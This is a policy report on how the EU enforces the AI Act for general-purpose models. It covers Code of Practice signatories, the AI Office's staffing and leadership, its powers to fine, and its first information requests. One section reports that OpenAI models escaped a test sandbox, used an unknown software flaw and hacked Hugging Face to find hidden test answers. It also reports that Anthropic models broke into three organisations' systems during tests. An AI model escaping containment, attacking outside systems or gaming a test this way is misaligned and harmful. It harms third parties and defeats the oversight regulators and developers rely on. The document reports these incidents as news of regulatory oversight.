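Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. It is unclear why the list is shorter. The big Chinese developers,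 such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on it.

The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Companies that don't sign face more work and closer scrutiny, which puts some pressure on them to sign. But the duties come from the Act and are the same for everyone, and Meta was able to refuse.

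Others complained that the industry had too much say. The drafting had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But in April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said that the big model developers had been given privileged access, including their own workshops with the experts in charge. The European Commission maintains that independent experts prepared the code with input from many groups. That doesn't really answer the complaint, since independent experts can still hear much more from one side than from the others. However, workable rules for training AI models are hard to write without talking at length to the few companies that train the largest ones.

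In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also wanted more time and asked the Commission to pause the rules for GPAI models and high-risk systems for two years. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. The Commission kept to this for GPAI models, but four months later it proposed the delay for high-risk systems.

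## The AI Office's staff, leadership and power to enforce

From August 2025 to August 2026, GPAI providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for neglecting those duties. It now can, and the AI Office handles enforcement.

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than an independent agency, so it hires under the Commission's staff rules and depends on the EU budget to grow. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, handle most of the work on the AI Act. The other four deal with research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for social purposes, and health. Because the Office promotes European AI as well as regulating it, its total headcount is higher than the number of people who enforce the law.

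Lucilla Sioli became director when the Office started work in June 2024 and still appears to hold the post. She previously ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry. Her deputy, Kilian Gross, was due to leave for another post in the same department, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025).

### How many people work there

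The Office had about 100 full-time posts in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of that year, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. By autumn it had more than 125 staff and wanted another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The AI Office missed the higher staffing target. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put its staff at 145 in July 2026, with 34 people in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. About 72 people, half the Office, therefore work in the two units that matter most for enforcement. Other counts of the safety unit range from 36 to just over 40.

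Press accounts disagree about whether more staff have arrived. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional people as a team that the EU had just rolled out. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these 38 posts, and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific, and it fits the fact that the Office was still advertising for about 40 people in late August, as De Biase (2026) noted in *L'AI Office si rafforza*. The Office wanted lawyers, engineers, social scientists and people who can model how AI companies respond to incentives.

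### The two empty chairs

Two of the AI Office's most important technical posts, head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were empty when it opened and stayed empty for a long time. The adviser guides how the Office tests and evaluates GPAI models. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the announcements would come in the summer of 2024 at the earliest.

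The news outlet Contexte reported that Dragoș Tudorache, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, would head the safety unit, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). The job instead went to Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, but not until December 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. By then the duties for the most advanced models had applied for four months.

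The search for the adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own officials. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake, because an official with the right scientific record would be very hard to find, and without a well-qualified adviser the Office would struggle to attract other scientists. They were right about how hard it would be to find such an official. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* that the Commission opened the search to outsiders in October 2024 because it had found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions.

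Dozens of people applied, but the post was still vacant in May 2025, and again in December. The Commission had said it would prefer a European, probably partly because of a dispute in 2023. That year it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after the French president and others objected.

The Commission finally chose Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, in time for the start of enforcement in August 2026. He works on verification (checking mathematically that a system will behave as intended) and specialises in systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. This background is relevant because he has to judge whether a company's safety tests prove anything.

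### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious reason. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Irish lawmaker Michael McNamara said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to negotiate.

Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must normally be EU citizens, although the rules allow exceptions. There is also pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this and thinks it is more of an unspoken political wish. This pressure shrinks a pool of candidates that is already small because many European AI specialists have moved to the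 United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

Much of this seems to be a choice, judging by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the institute has no law to enforce and can spend its time on research, but the EU could still copy its hiring rules.

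### Help from outside

The AI Office can draw on outside advice. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed two advisory bodies for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, including specialists in advanced AI and technical auditing. It advises on systemic risks, which models pose them and how to evaluate those models. Under the Act, it can also alert the Office to a model that may be dangerous, even one below the compute threshold.

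The Advisory Forum represents companies, researchers and campaign groups, and covers a wider range of subjects. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected two co-chairs, one from a digital-rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. They also adopted rules of procedure and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but his newsletter mostly summarises other people's reporting. The Forum is still choosing its subjects, and the Panel will probably be more useful in the first cases.

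The Office has also opened an online tool for complaints from the public, a confidential one for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model and think its provider is breaking the rules. Because the Office is so small, a report from an engineer inside a company could help it more than several new inspectors would.

### Who supervises what

The Office mainly oversees GPAI models, but the Act's original text also let it supervise AI systems whose provider had made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities were responsible for most other AI systems.

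The 2026 amendments gave the Office sole charge of many such systems. It now also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU regulates more strictly under another law, the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission, the Office also enforces the bans and the transparency rules for these products.

This makes sense because the Office already has to understand the models, but it also gives the same small staff more to do. The resulting oversight can be complicated. For example, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so one Commission team examines it under the Digital Services Act and the AI Office examines it under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

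National authorities remain responsible for everything else, including most of the recruitment and credit software that will count as high-risk. Most countries missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up these authorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). Finland was the first with fully working powers, in January 2026, according to *AI regulation in Europe*, a blog post by VinciWorks, which sells compliance training. Italy was also early, with a national AI law and, since September, rules on police use of AI and criminal penalties, as Fragala describes in *Italy's AI framework*.

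The Commission says that enforcement depends on countries naming these authorities and giving them enough resources. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the slower countries until December 2027 for the largest part of the job, but the bans already apply.

### From a question to a fine

The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's safety measures with the provider. It held these throughout the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them the first tool of choice and says they will continue. If talking isn't enough, the Commission has stronger options:

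1. **Request information.** A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send a second one, and after that it can fine the company for failing to reply.
2. **Evaluate the model.** The Commission can demand access and test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can include the source code.
3. **Require changes.** It can order the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
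4. **Impose a fine.**

The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The 7% maximum is for prohibited practices, though some press accounts, including Transformer's, give it for GPAI providers.

The second power may prove the most useful. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble accessing some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Providers could refuse access then, but a refusal can now lead to a fine.

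Open-weight models would be hard to recall. The Commission can stop a company from offering one, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### The first requests

The Office used its new powers within about three weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the questions more complex than the title suggests.

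More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after its release. She did not name the companies.

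### OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing exemption

The questions about theft and monitoring followed incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

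Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's leading lawmakers on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a news item on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. Both statements can be true, because a report to the Commission doesn't automatically reach the Parliament.

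The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. These requests may have been some of the August requests, because Virkkunen described their subjects in almost the same words.

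In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, but formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

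In any such case, OpenAI and Anthropic could invoke the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, because they were testing these models when the models escaped. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The exemption may help the companies less than it seems. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its risks, and that duty presumably continued during further tests. The Commission would have a much harder case with an unreleased prototype. That would leave a gap, because a prototype still being tested may well be more dangerous than the released product.

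### Is the Office strong enough?

Many people in Brussels think the AI Office lacks the resources to do its job. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote that its resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". One of them, Axel Voss, belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In the autumn he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times also found that a lack of staff and money had hampered the Office, according to Uuk's October newsletter.

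The Commission's main reply is that it has the expertise. Virkkunen told the Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff, more than 40 people by her count, have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Cybersecurity expertise is useful after the summer's incidents, but the unit also has to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or manipulate people on a large scale.

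Given the shortage, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to use its powers early, because she thinks the first three to six months will "set the tone for years". The Office seems to be doing roughly that. It sent copyright questions to many companies, but these require fairly little work from its staff, and it has reserved the safety questions for a smaller group.

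Asking companies questions is easier than checking their answers, though. In November, several think tanks and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, for example about training compute and test results. This is the most serious of the criticisms, because a company can answer every question on time and still be wrong about its own model, and the Office can find that out only by testing the model itself. The Office now has the legal right to do so, but none of the enforcement steps reported so far is a formal evaluation.

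More staff wouldn't remove the political risk either. In July President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar reaction, and the Commission, not the Office's engineers, will have to decide whether to risk it.

In an article that the European Business Review republished, Voss called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Those units will have only about 110, even if the EU budget pays for all 38 extra posts and all of them go there.
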